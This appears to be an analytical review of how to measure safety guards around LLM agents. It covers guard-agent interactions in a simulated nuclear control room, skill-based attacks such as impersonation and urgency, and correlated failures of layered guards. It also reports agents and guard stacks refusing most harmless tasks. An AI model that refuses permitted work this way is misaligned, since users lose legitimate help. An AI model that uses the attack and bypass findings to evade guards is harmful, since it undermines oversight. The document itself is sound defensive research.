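The household benchmark includes more guards. Ranking its 12 configurations by bypass rate and by hazard rate gives similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for the GPT-4o agent (1 would mean identical orders). Excluding RoboGuard raises the correlation to 0.96. But the bypass rate comes from the same runs as the hazard rate, not from a static test on recorded examples. The correlation therefore shows that guards that detect more attacks usually prevent more harm, but not that a static test can predict either.

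### A study that could settle the question

A better study would test perhaps 20 guards on the same agent. An observed rank correlation of 0.8 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92. That would be enough to show that static scores help predict a guard's effect, but not to measure precisely how much.

The static and running tests should cover the same risks. *MobileGrail* (2026), which tests a guard for phone agents, uses one benchmark for its static test and another to compare an agent with and without the guard. Any difference between the results could come from the cases, the running agent or both. One way to avoid this is to run the static cases with an agent. *DreamGuard* (2026) took 100 cases from a static benchmark and gave an agent simulated tools to act them out, with the guard checking each call.

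The researchers would first run the agent on, say, 200 tasks, three times each, with no guard able to intervene. They would log every proposed action and have people label the unsafe ones. All 20 guards could then judge the same log, since none would have affected the runs. This would give each guard's miss rate on the unsafe actions the agent proposed, to compare with its score on a general test set. The repeated runs would show how often outcomes change by chance.

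Next, the researchers would run the agent with each guard on the same tasks, again three times per task, for a total of 12,000 runs. They would record attempts, blocks, revisions, halted tasks and final outcomes, and compare each guard's results with the unguarded runs task by task. Repeating some tasks with a guard that ends the run at its first block would help separate the effect of retries from that of detection.

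If the general test set ranked the guards correctly, developers could use it to choose between them. If only the scores on the agent's own attempts ranked them correctly, developers would need to collect attempts from their agent before testing any guard. If neither score ranked them correctly, developers would have to test each promising guard in the running system, and they could use the logs of revisions and halted tasks to help find out why the scores failed.

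## Does a guard work equally well around different agents?

A study of 20 guards with one agent would show which guards work best with that agent. But if a guard's effect depends on the agent, which statisticians call an *interaction*, the company that sells the guard can't give a single figure, such as 60% of attacks stopped, that is right for every customer whichever agent they run.

A guard is likely to work better around some agents than others, because agents make different mistakes. Suppose a guard misses 5% of payments to the wrong account and 80% of payments for the wrong amount. If 90% of an agent's prohibited attempts are payments to the wrong account and the rest are for the wrong amount, the guard misses 12.5% of them. If another agent's proportions are reversed, the same guard misses 72.5%. Agents may also differ in which mistakes both they and the guard fail to recognize, and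 in what they do after the guard blocks them.

### The two-by-two test

The smallest test that can detect an interaction uses two agents, each run with and without the same guard. The results might look like this invented example:

| | Attack success without the guard | Attack success with the guard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Agent B | 10% | 5% | −5 points |

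The interaction is the difference between the two changes, which is 15 percentage points here. But the guard halved attack success for both agents, so there is no interaction if we measure the change as a proportion. The proportion is the more natural measure if the guard has the same miss rate with both agents and doesn't affect how often they attempt prohibited actions. A tester should publish all four rates so that readers can calculate either measure. If the guard helps one agent and harms the other, there is an interaction on both measures.

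Interactions are hard to estimate because the errors in all four rates add up. If the rates are similar, a tester needs about twice as many runs in each of the four cells to estimate the interaction as precisely as the guard's effect on one agent.

### A simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that a guard's effect depends on the agents it protects. It tests teams of five agents in a simulated nuclear power plant. The agents in a team all use the same model and act as the senior reactor operator, reactor operator, turbine operator, field operator and safety adviser. An attacker sends the team up to ten messages, adapting each one to the result of the last.

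The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. The researchers can switch on ten guard layers, which include a check on the source of incoming messages and a requirement that two people approve important actions. Two other controls always stay on: a fixed rule that classifies each action by the authority it needs, and a simulated human who approves high-impact actions.

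With all ten layers on, attack success fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4-mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a guard independently of the model it protects.

They suggest that the guards need structured outputs to act on, such as a formal action request or a citation of a procedure. They write that more of Claude's harmful messages were ordinary prose, so the guards had nothing to check. They consider this mechanism plausible but did not measure it. It could explain why the guards failed to help Claude, but not why they would make things worse, because a guard that never acts leaves the rate unchanged.

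A guard can raise the effect rate only if the agent makes more attempts when the guard is on, or if the guard blocks something that would have prevented harm. The second could plausibly happen in a control room, where operators may have to start emergency cooling after a leak. But the rise for Claude was only two points and may be due to chance.

### Four conditions for each model

The overall figures are averages over four conditions. The plant was either running normally or had a small coolant leak, and the team either had its safety adviser or did not. Each cell contains about 72 sessions.

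| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini, layers off | Layers on | Change | Claude Haiku 4.5, layers off | Layers on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, adviser | 18.1% | 1.4% | −16.7 | 33.3% | 43.1% | +9.8 |
| Normal, no adviser | 26.4% | 20.8% | −5.6 | 38.2% | 33.3% | −4.9 |
| Leak, adviser | 40.3% | 29.2% | −11.1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0 |
| Leak, no adviser | 23.6% | 29.2% | +5.6 | 40.8% | 44.4% | +3.6 |

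Lee and colleagues write that the direction of the effect depends on the model, not the configuration. These results don't support that, since for each model attack success rose in at least one condition and fell in at least one other. The paper's text may mix up the conditions. It gives GPT-5.4-mini's 11.1-point fall as the result for a leak without an adviser, but the table shows a 5.6-point rise for that condition.

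Approximate 95% confidence intervals show how much of this could be chance:

| Comparison | Estimate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, all conditions | −6.9 | −14 to 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all conditions | +2.1 | −6 to 10 |
| Interaction, all conditions | 9.0 | −1 to 20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, normal with adviser | −16.7 | −26 to −7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, normal with adviser | +9.8 | −6 to 26 |
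| Interaction, normal with adviser | 26.4 | 8 to 45 |

The overall benefit for GPT-5.4-mini is borderline, and the data don't show that the guards harmed Claude. The overall interaction could also be zero. The interaction is clearly larger than chance would usually produce in only one of the four conditions, normal operation with an adviser, even after allowing for its being the largest of the four. In the other three, it averages about 3 points, with an interval from −9 to 16.

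That one result remains suggestive. The intervals assume that the sessions are independent, but each cell has 36 groups of attacks with two trials per group, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Lee and colleagues also note that every model ran with a single random seed, and they ask for repeated runs before anyone relies on the largest differences.

The attacks also differed between models. The paper describes the 1.4% and 43.1% as results on an identical set of attacks, but elsewhere says that the attacker generated new messages for each model. The gap between the two figures therefore reflects chance differences in the attacks as well as the models' behaviour. Generating new messages is reasonable, because a real attacker would adapt too, but it adds noise that a single run can't average out.

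### When the guard changes with the agent

The interaction comes from the conditions in which the team had an adviser. Without an adviser, attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 25.0% of sessions whether the guard layers were on or off, and attacks on Claude succeeded in about 39% either way. With an adviser, the layers lowered attack success from 29.2% to 15.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it from 33.3% to 38.2% for Claude.

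The adviser reviews the team's decisions, much like a guard, but it uses the same model as the rest of the team. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.4-mini with Claude, they changed the adviser too. In their logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from impersonators that the GPT-5.4-mini adviser vetoed. Lee and colleagues sensibly conclude that a safety layer built on a language model depends on which model it uses.

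Part of the protection changed along with the agent, so the experiment isn't a clean two-by-two test. If both teams had the same adviser, the interaction might disappear and the guard layers might work equally well for both. In that case, a developer could protect a Claude team by giving it a GPT-5.4-mini adviser. I chose the grouping after the results were known, so it can suggest this explanation but is weaker as proof.

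### The same attacks on four models

To keep chance differences between attacks from affecting the comparison, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models. Attacks succeeded in 8.7% of sessions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-35B, and 12.1% for Gemma 4 26B. Claude had the lowest rate here, but in the main test it was the weaker of the two models, with attacks succeeding in 37.5% of sessions overall. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because recorded messages stay the same whatever the model does and the researchers selected which sessions to replay.

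The replay used the same attacks on each model, but each session kept its original configuration, so no attack ran both with and without the guard layers. Attacks on Gemma succeeded in 11 of 76 sessions without the layers and 7 of 73 with them. For Qwen, the figures were 7 of 76 and 10 of 73. The success rates again moved in opposite directions, but either change could easily be chance.

Of the 149 sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues describe the models' weaknesses as nearly disjoint, but with failure rates this low, there would be little overlap even if the models failed independently. In that case, we would expect about 55 sessions to defeat at least one model, about nine to defeat two or more, and 0.02 to defeat all four. In fact, 13 sessions defeated two or more, so the results look much like independent failures, with slightly more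 overlap if anything. Each model faced each attack once, so some failures might not recur even with the same model.

The models may still have different weaknesses. Attacks that impersonated someone in authority succeeded in 7 of 31 sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 2 of 31 against Qwen. Attacks that claimed urgency succeeded in 4 of 48 sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 8 of 48 against Qwen. If these differences are real, a guard that specialises in detecting impersonation would help GPT-5.4-mini more than Qwen.

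Lee and colleagues also propose a panel of all four models, in which an action goes ahead only if every member allows it. Since no session defeated all four, they calculate that the panel would have reduced attack success to 0%. They rightly call this an upper bound on the benefit. Each model ran the plant separately, and a model that avoided a harmful action in its own session might still approve that action when another model proposed it. An attacker could also adapt to the panel by targeting its weakest member. Letting any member veto an action would also block more legitimate actions, which could be dangerous during a leak. Even if the panel had stopped all 149 attacks, the true attack success rate could be as high as 2%.

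### The same model in two harnesses

The harness can change a model's capability scores, and it could also change how much a guard helps. Two benchmarks offer further evidence of how harnesses affect safety. Both concern *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

For *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 155 cases in which the user's request is harmless but the skill or its supporting files contain an attack. A fixed rule for each case checks whether the unsafe behaviour occurred. For *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) instead collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and paired each with an ordinary task. A language model judged the runs and counted an unsafe action even if the sandbox blocked it, so the *OpenSkillRisk* figure is closer to an attempt rate.

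Both studies ran some models in two harnesses, Codex and Claude Code:

| Benchmark | Model | Unsafe in Codex | Unsafe in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSafetyBench | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 33.5% |
| SkillSafetyBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| OpenSkillRisk | GLM-5.1 | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| OpenSkillRisk | DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.5% | 30.0% |

In SkillSafetyBench, Claude Code was much safer than Codex when both ran GLM-5.1, but no safer when both ran MiniMax-M2.7. The gap between the harnesses was about 17 points larger with GLM-5.1, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 32. But OpenSkillRisk found no such gap with GLM-5.1. The two benchmarks use different attacks, and Liu and colleagues also gave every agent a prompt that put the user's goals above the skill's instructions. A comparison of harnesses on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

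The two comparisons show that a tester checking whether a guard's effect carries over to other agents should treat the same model in a new harness as a new agent, although neither comparison involves a guard.

Jin and colleagues tested two defences on 60 of their cases. Written safety guidance for Codex with GPT-5.4 reduced successful attacks from 25 to 18. Runtime guards for Claude Code with GLM-5.1 made almost no difference, with 19 successful attacks without the guards and 20 with them. The guards blocked calls in six cases, but the attack still succeeded in four of those.

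The written guidance isn't necessarily the better defence. Each defence ran with only one agent, so the difference could come from the defence, the agent or the combination. Testing each defence with the other agent would help separate these explanations. Results also vary by chance. Three runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 on the same 60 cases, with no added defence, produced 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks.

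### One set of safety instructions, four models

Liu and colleagues tested one defence with four models. Their "guard skill" is a set of safety instructions that the agent itself reads, not a component outside the model. Its effect depends on whether the agent follows the instructions, so it is more likely to vary between agents than the effect of an external check.

When the agent could choose whether to load the guard skill, the rate of unsafe actions fell by only 0.8 to 4.2 points. An agent has to suspect a risk before it looks for advice. Loading the instructions in advance lowered the rate more. The last column shows how often agents then refused or blocked harmless tasks, measured on a separate set of 40 benign skills.

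| Model | Unsafe without guard skill | Unsafe with it preloaded | Fall in points | Fall as a proportion | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39.2% | 28.1% | 11.0 | 28% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 22.4% | 21.3 | 49% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 7.2% | 13.3 | 65% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.3% | 14.4% | 17.9 | 55% | 17.5% |

The instructions helped all four models. Gemini gained most in percentage points and Claude gained most proportionally, which again shows why testers should publish the underlying rates. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Liu and colleagues ran each task only once. They also wrote the instructions using their benchmark's own list of attack types, so the benefit may be smaller against other attacks.

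The differences in false refusals are much too large to be due to chance. Claude refused or blocked 24 of the 40 harmless tasks, compared with two for Gemini. The harness can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also ran in Claude Code and refused only seven. A developer who had tested the guard skill only with Gemini would not have known that it could make a Claude agent refuse or block most harmless tasks. Claude's low rate of unsafe actions may also be partly due to how readily it abandons tasks.

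External guards can also improve several models' work. *GuardianAgentBench* tested six models with the same set of rule-based checks on tool calls. Every model scored higher with the checks than with a defensive system prompt, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. However, the benchmark measures whether agents call the right tools and answer correctly, so it doesn't show that a guard prevents the same share of harm for each model.

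### What a replication would need

The smallest useful experiment would repeat the control-room test that gave the one suggestive result, normal operation with an adviser, but vary the adviser's model separately from the team's. Researchers would run a GPT-5.4-mini team and a Claude team, each with an adviser based on either model and with the guard layers on and off, for a total of eight combinations. If the guards' effect changed with the adviser's model, the original result would mainly reflect a change in the protection. If it changed with the team's model, the result would reflect an interaction between guard and agent.

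If the true interaction were 26 points, about 70 sessions per combination would give an 80% chance of detecting it. But the largest of several observed effects is usually an overestimate. Detecting an interaction half that size, 13 points, would take about 280 sessions per combination, or 2,240 in total. Detecting the overall interaction of 9 points would take about 800 sessions in each of the four cells of a two-by-two test.

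The researchers should replay a fixed set of messages against every team, with the guards on and off, so that they can make paired comparisons. They should also use an attacker that adapts, with the same goals and budget in every combination. They should repeat each attack with several seeds and calculate uncertainty by attack, because trials of the same attack are not independent. By logging every proposed action, they could tell whether the guards failed to recognise Claude's actions or never received them.

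The attacks should also cover more than one kind of threat, because a guard that works equally well around every agent against one threat could still fail against another. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for multi-agent systems. Two defences that check each action reduced a compromised agent's attack success by 60 points on coding tasks, but gave no measurable protection when agents colluded.

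Two teams could show that a guard's effect depends on the agent, but not how much the effect usually varies. To measure that, researchers would need to test the same guard with perhaps a dozen agents, including some that share a model and some that share a harness. If the guard stopped a similar proportion of attacks for all of them, its developer could publish that proportion with a range. If the proportion varied widely or the guard's effect changed direction, customers would have to test the guard with their own agent. Either way, the researchers should measure false refusals for each agent, since the guard skill's effect on these varied most.

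## Can the strength of several guards be calculated from their separate results?

A customer who has tested a guard with its own agent may still want a second guard in case the first misses something. The provider with five optional guards has 32 combinations to test, so a reliable way to calculate the combined effect from five separate results would avoid most of that testing.

A second guard is likely to help. A forged invoice may fool a classifier, but a £500 limit on the agent's bank credential works however genuine the invoice looks. The usual way to calculate the combined effect of two guards is to multiply their miss rates. If each misses 10% of prohibited attempts, together they should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%.

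Multiplying the guards' separate failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if the guards fail independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that advice on securing language models recommends layers of guards on this assumption, although earlier work had not tested it for any pair of guards.

### The joint-failure formula

For two guards that judge the same attempts, the share that both miss is:

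joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the guards' misses. If the guards fail independently, ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to p₁p₂. If they miss exactly the same attempts, ρ is 1. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two guards.

A similar calculation applies to false refusals, because a harmless request gets through only if neither guard blocks it. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of prohibited attempts and each wrongly block 10% of harmless requests:

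| Correlation | Both guards miss a prohibited attempt | At least one guard blocks a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Correlated misses let more attacks past a pair of guards, while correlated false alarms reduce the number of harmless requests the pair blocks. The two correlations can differ, so a developer would ideally choose guards that miss different attacks and wrongly block the same harmless requests.

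If two guards each miss 10% of attempts and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second guard misses 55% of the attempts that get past the first. Adding it still reduces the overall miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. A second guard helps whenever it blocks anything the first one misses, but multiplying their separate miss rates gives the correct joint rate only when the correlation is 0.

A second guard can be useless even when the correlation ρ between the two guards' misses is low. If one guard misses 10% of attempts and the other misses 40%, ρ can't exceed 0.41. At that value, the weaker guard misses everything that the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

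### Why independent programs fail together

Engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program. The system would run every version and use the majority's answer. Copies of a hardware component mostly fail from wear, at different times, but a mistake in a program's design shows up whenever the program receives an input that triggers it.

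Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. In their illustration, two coins each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%, rather than the 25% that independence would give.

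The same reasoning applies to guards. Let d be the chance that a guard of some type misses a particular attempt. Two guards of that type, built separately, both miss it with probability d². Averaged over all attempts, this gives:

joint miss rate = p² + variance of d

The variance in miss rate across attempts is zero only if every attempt is equally hard. Suppose two guards each miss 2% of the easier half of attempts and 18% of the harder half, and their misses are independent within each half. Each guard misses 10% of attempts overall, but both miss 1.6%, not the 1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. The relative error grows with the number of guards. For five such guards, the true joint miss rate would be more than nine times the predicted rate.

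Eckhardt and Lee show how large the error from assuming independent failures can become in very reliable systems. In one of their hypothetical examples, the average program failed on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as one. After allowing for some inputs being more difficult than others, they found an improvement of only about 100 times. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs instead of five.

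Adding programs to a majority vote can also make it less reliable. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely. Most guards don't have this problem because any one of them can block an action. An extra guard therefore can't increase the joint miss rate unless it changes what the other guards or the agent do.

Using different methods can reduce joint failures, as Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. In the guard example, suppose the cases that are hard for the first guard are easy for the second, and vice versa. Each guard still misses 10% overall, but the joint miss rate is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. This improvement requires that different cases be hard for each guard, which a developer can't assume just because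 the guards work differently.

These models describe the average over many pairs of programs, but a developer with two particular guards needs to know how reliable that specific pair is. Popov and Strigini (1998) address this problem for pairs of programs in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*.

### A million tests of 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

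The researchers then ran every program on a million new tests. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Shared teaching doesn't explain the result, because in a preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. Some faults were natural mistakes. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero.

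The published counts also show that, on average, a pair of programs failed together on about 13 tests in a million. This was about 54 times less often than a single program failed, so the second program was very useful. But it was about 36 times more often than the result of multiplying the separate failure rates, which assumes that the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that program versions fail independently, but only for their application, and said that using several versions might still achieve the required reliability. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later review, *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found clear evidence that diverse programs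 improve reliability but no agreement on how much.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the reliability models assume inputs arrive with fixed probabilities, whereas an attacker can choose the inputs to a guard. In the example where the same attempts are hard for both guards to stop, an attacker who used only those attempts would get past both guards 3.2% of the time, twice the average.

### Seven guards around a chatbot

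Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven guards on two open-weight chat models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. Neither model had tools, so the study measures harmful answers rather than harmful actions. The main results are for Vicuna.

Five of the guards can block a request or an answer. Two are filters that look for unusual text. Two are probes that read the model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. The fifth is a classifier, a separate eight-billion-parameter model that judges both the request and the answer.

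The remaining two change how the model produces its answer. A refusal prompt adds instructions that encourage caution. A voting guard gives the model several slightly altered copies of the request and returns an answer from the majority, whether that majority complied or refused. Like the guard skill that Liu and colleagues tested, the refusal prompt isn't strictly an external guard.

The researchers used an automated attack to try to get Vicuna to answer each of 100 harmful requests. The attack adapted to each guard, and they ran it three times. They then repeated the experiment with a different attack that had about one-thirtieth of the search budget. They measured false refusals on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

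| Guard | Attack success, main attack | Attack success, second attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Voting guard | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the classifier made a large difference against the main attack, but it made little difference against the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that 81% of the second attack's attempts failed with the classifier on, but 78% failed with no guard. The refusal prompt had no benefit against the main attack and a large benefit against the second.

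This is the study's best evidence for layering guards. A developer who tested only the main attack would keep the classifier and discard the refusal prompt, leaving little protection against the second attack. A system with both guards might resist both attacks, although the refusal prompt has the highest false-refusal rate of any single guard.

### Three ways to measure shared failure

A tester has to define "together" before measuring whether guards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed define three quantities that are easy to confuse.

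Two guards have a *shared vulnerability by behaviour* on a harmful request if an attacker gets the forbidden answer past each guard separately, using a different prompt for each. Guard B might still have blocked the prompt that got past guard A, and vice versa.

The tester measures *joint failure on the same input* by giving both guards the same prompt and recording whether both let it through. The joint-failure formula requires this measurement.

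*Success against the assembled stack* means using one prompt to get a harmful answer through all the guards in order, as an attacker would have to do in practice. This may be harder than defeating each guard separately, or easier if one guard changes the input in a way that weakens another. Neither of the other quantities determines success against the stack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results do not clearly show that the guards have similar weaknesses. Among the 15 pairs of guards that exclude the classifier, the correlation between successful attacks was 0.49 to 0.65. As a control, they compared separate runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no guards, and the results had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of guards exceeded this average by more than 0.03, which is less than the 0.09 by which the control itself varied between pairs of runs.

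On Vicuna, most of the correlation comes from differences in how hard the requests are, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest. Vicuna resists some harmful requests more than others, so attacks tend to fail on the same requests whichever guard is present. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded without guards, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17, a reduction of 71%. On Llama 2, the reduction was only 34%.

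The choice of repair depends on why the guards fail together. If they share a blind spot, the developer could replace one of them. If they fail together because the model readily answers certain requests, replacing one with another guard that depends on the model in the same way might achieve little, and retraining the model could help more. The formula counts joint failures the same way whatever their cause.

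### The same prompt for every guard

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint failure by giving all seven guards the same 800 attack prompts. They also gave the prompts to Vicuna without a guard. The unguarded test was essential because two of the guards had a correlation of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe let through all 800 prompts, so Vicuna gave the same answers as it did without them. The anomaly filter blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the classifier blocked 786.

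A high block rate can also be a poor measure of how much harm a guard prevents. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts (64%), but the correlation between successful attacks with and without the probe was still 0.965. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Multiplying the attack success rates measured with each guard is a common mistake in calculating their combined effect, because it counts the model's own resistance to attacks twice. For example, 73.5% of the shared attacks on Vicuna succeeded with the likelihood filter in place, and the same percentage succeeded with the early-layer probe. Neither guard had any effect, but multiplying the two rates gives 54%, which wrongly implies that together they stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

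A better calculation measures each guard against the unguarded model. If A₀ is the attack success rate without guards, and A₁ and A₂ are the rates with each guard alone, then:

predicted rate with both = A₀ × (A₁/A₀) × (A₂/A₀) = A₁A₂/A₀

An inactive guard now has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the prediction unchanged. Using this ratio is also the right way to test whether gains multiply, because it counts the model's resistance only once.

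### Predicted and measured attack success

Alotaibi and Ahmed instead used the separate results to predict that a request would be vulnerable in the assembled stack only if the attack had succeeded against every guard individually. They then attacked the assembled stack, where any one guard could block the request.

Their predictions and measurements for Vicuna appear below, along with predictions from the corrected multiplication, calculated from the published rates:

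| Guards | Overlaid results | Corrected multiplication | Measured | Best single guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 65% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 74% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and voting guard | 59% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| Six guards, without the classifier | 47% | 64% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |

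The six weaker guards together scored 57% (lower is better), which was better than the 65% for the best of them alone but worse than the 47% that Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted. The difference between the predicted and actual results was statistically significant (p = 0.002). None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between guards that separate tests can't reveal. Chance may explain much of it. The same attack succeeds on somewhat different requests each time it runs, so overlaying several runs removes requests on which one attack happened to fail. With the unguarded success rate of 74% and correlation of 0.62, the joint-failure formula gives:

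0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

Overlaying two runs of Vicuna without guards would therefore predict a rate of 67%, but the true rate was 74%. This seven-point gap is similar to the gaps for the four pairs. Overlaying six runs would lower the prediction further.

Corrected multiplication did better, and its predictions for the pairs were within two percentage points of the measured rates. But this was an easy test, because most guards had almost no effect, so any sensible method would predict little change. For the six-guard stack, the uncertainty in each rate accumulates, so we can conclude little from the difference between 64% and 57%.

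The correction also fails on Llama 2. Attacks succeeded in 15% of attempts with no guard and 50% with the voting guard, a ratio of more than 3. The guard made much less difference when both conditions used the same prompts. Most of the gap arose because the search against the voting guard had found prompts that also worked better on the unguarded model. The ratio is meaningful only if the attacks in both conditions are equally strong.

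### How false refusals accumulate

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each of the seven guards around Vicuna alone on 100 harmless requests. Sixty of the requests were refused by at least one guard, so they predicted a false-refusal rate of 60% for the assembled stack. The stack refused 83 of the 100.

The other 23 refused requests had passed every guard when each was tested alone. Guards that only inspected the original request could not have produced these refusals, because a request that passed each check would also pass all of them together. But the refusal prompt and the voting guard change what the model reads.

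Two guards together can refuse a request that neither would refuse alone. Suppose a user asks how to kill a stalled computer process. With only the refusal prompt, the model is more cautious about the word "kill" but still answers. With only the voting guard, the model refuses one of four altered copies of the request, and the majority vote still produces an answer. With both guards, the more cautious model refuses three of the four copies, so the vote produces a refusal.

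This explanation for the 23 refusals is plausible, but the paper doesn't isolate the combination that caused them. Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes responded to the altered generation. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes check the original request before the refusal prompt and voting guard take effect.

If the guards refused requests independently, multiplying their separate pass rates would predict a false refusal rate of 81%, close to the measured 83%. The match is a coincidence, because the calculation counts Vicuna's own false refusals seven times. For seven guards that did nothing, it would predict 1 − 0.92⁷, or 44%, though Vicuna refuses only 8% without guards. Counting Vicuna's refusals once lowers the prediction for the real stack to about 68%, 15 points below the measurement.

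Adding the other six guards to the classifier greatly increased false refusals, with little gain in protection against the main attack. The classifier alone had an attack success rate of 3.0% and a false-refusal rate of 26%. With all seven guards, the rates were 2.3% and 83%. The difference in attack success could easily be chance, but the full stack refused 57 more of the 100 harmless requests.

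The assembled stack refused 398 of the 400 harmless requests in another set, taken from a benchmark designed to detect excessive refusals. It would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests, since both test sets concentrate on requests that a cautious model is likely to refuse. But a developer who tested the guards separately would still have underestimated how often the stack refuses harmless requests.

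### How far the seven-guard results extend

Both models date from 2023, have seven billion parameters and are far weaker than current agents. The attacks were single-prompt requests for harmful answers. The study includes no tool calls, prompt injections or chances for an agent to retry a blocked action.

The strong classifier also made the full stack difficult to study, because attack success was 2% or 3% and all the predictions were close to the measured rate. Removing the classifier made the comparisons more informative, but most of the six remaining guards had little effect. A stack of several moderately effective guards would be a better test of multiplication. Low attack success was also a problem with Llama 2, where attacks on the unguarded model succeeded too rarely to estimate the correlations reliably.

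Grading adds uncertainty. Two automated graders agreed on 78% to 87% of the sampled Vicuna answers from the main experiment. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult cases, and found 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Using the human labels raised the measured attack success by up to six points for individual guards but didn't change the finding that no pair's correlation clearly exceeded the no-guard control.

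The difference between 74% without guards and 3% with the classifier is much too large for these grading errors to explain. The errors matter more for differences of a few points between the weaker guards.

### Two layers in a research agent

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, tested layers around a more realistic agent, NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches for sources, summarises them, reviews its draft and produces a report. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, gave it 2,200 requests that embedded harmful content in scientific topics, with 200 in each of 11 categories, such as violence and unauthorised advice.

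The defence combined prompt rules for handling unsafe material, which applied when the model summarised sources and reviewed its draft, with a small guard model that checked the final stage. With both layers, attack success fell from 24.0% to 3.7%, or from about 528 successful attacks to 81. The defence also reduced the spread of harmful content between stages of the agent's work.

This is good evidence that the combination helped. The exact rates are less certain, because a language model judged the results and the three candidate judges agreed only 66% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues report minimal loss of task completion but give no figure.

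The result doesn't show whether the two gains multiplied. Together, the layers left 3.7/24.0, or about 15%, of the successful attacks. Multiplying the separate results would give this figure if each layer alone had left 39%, but the figure would be the same if the guard alone had left 15% and the prompt rules had added nothing. Ghosh and colleagues describe the layers as complementary but publish no overall attack success rate for either one alone.

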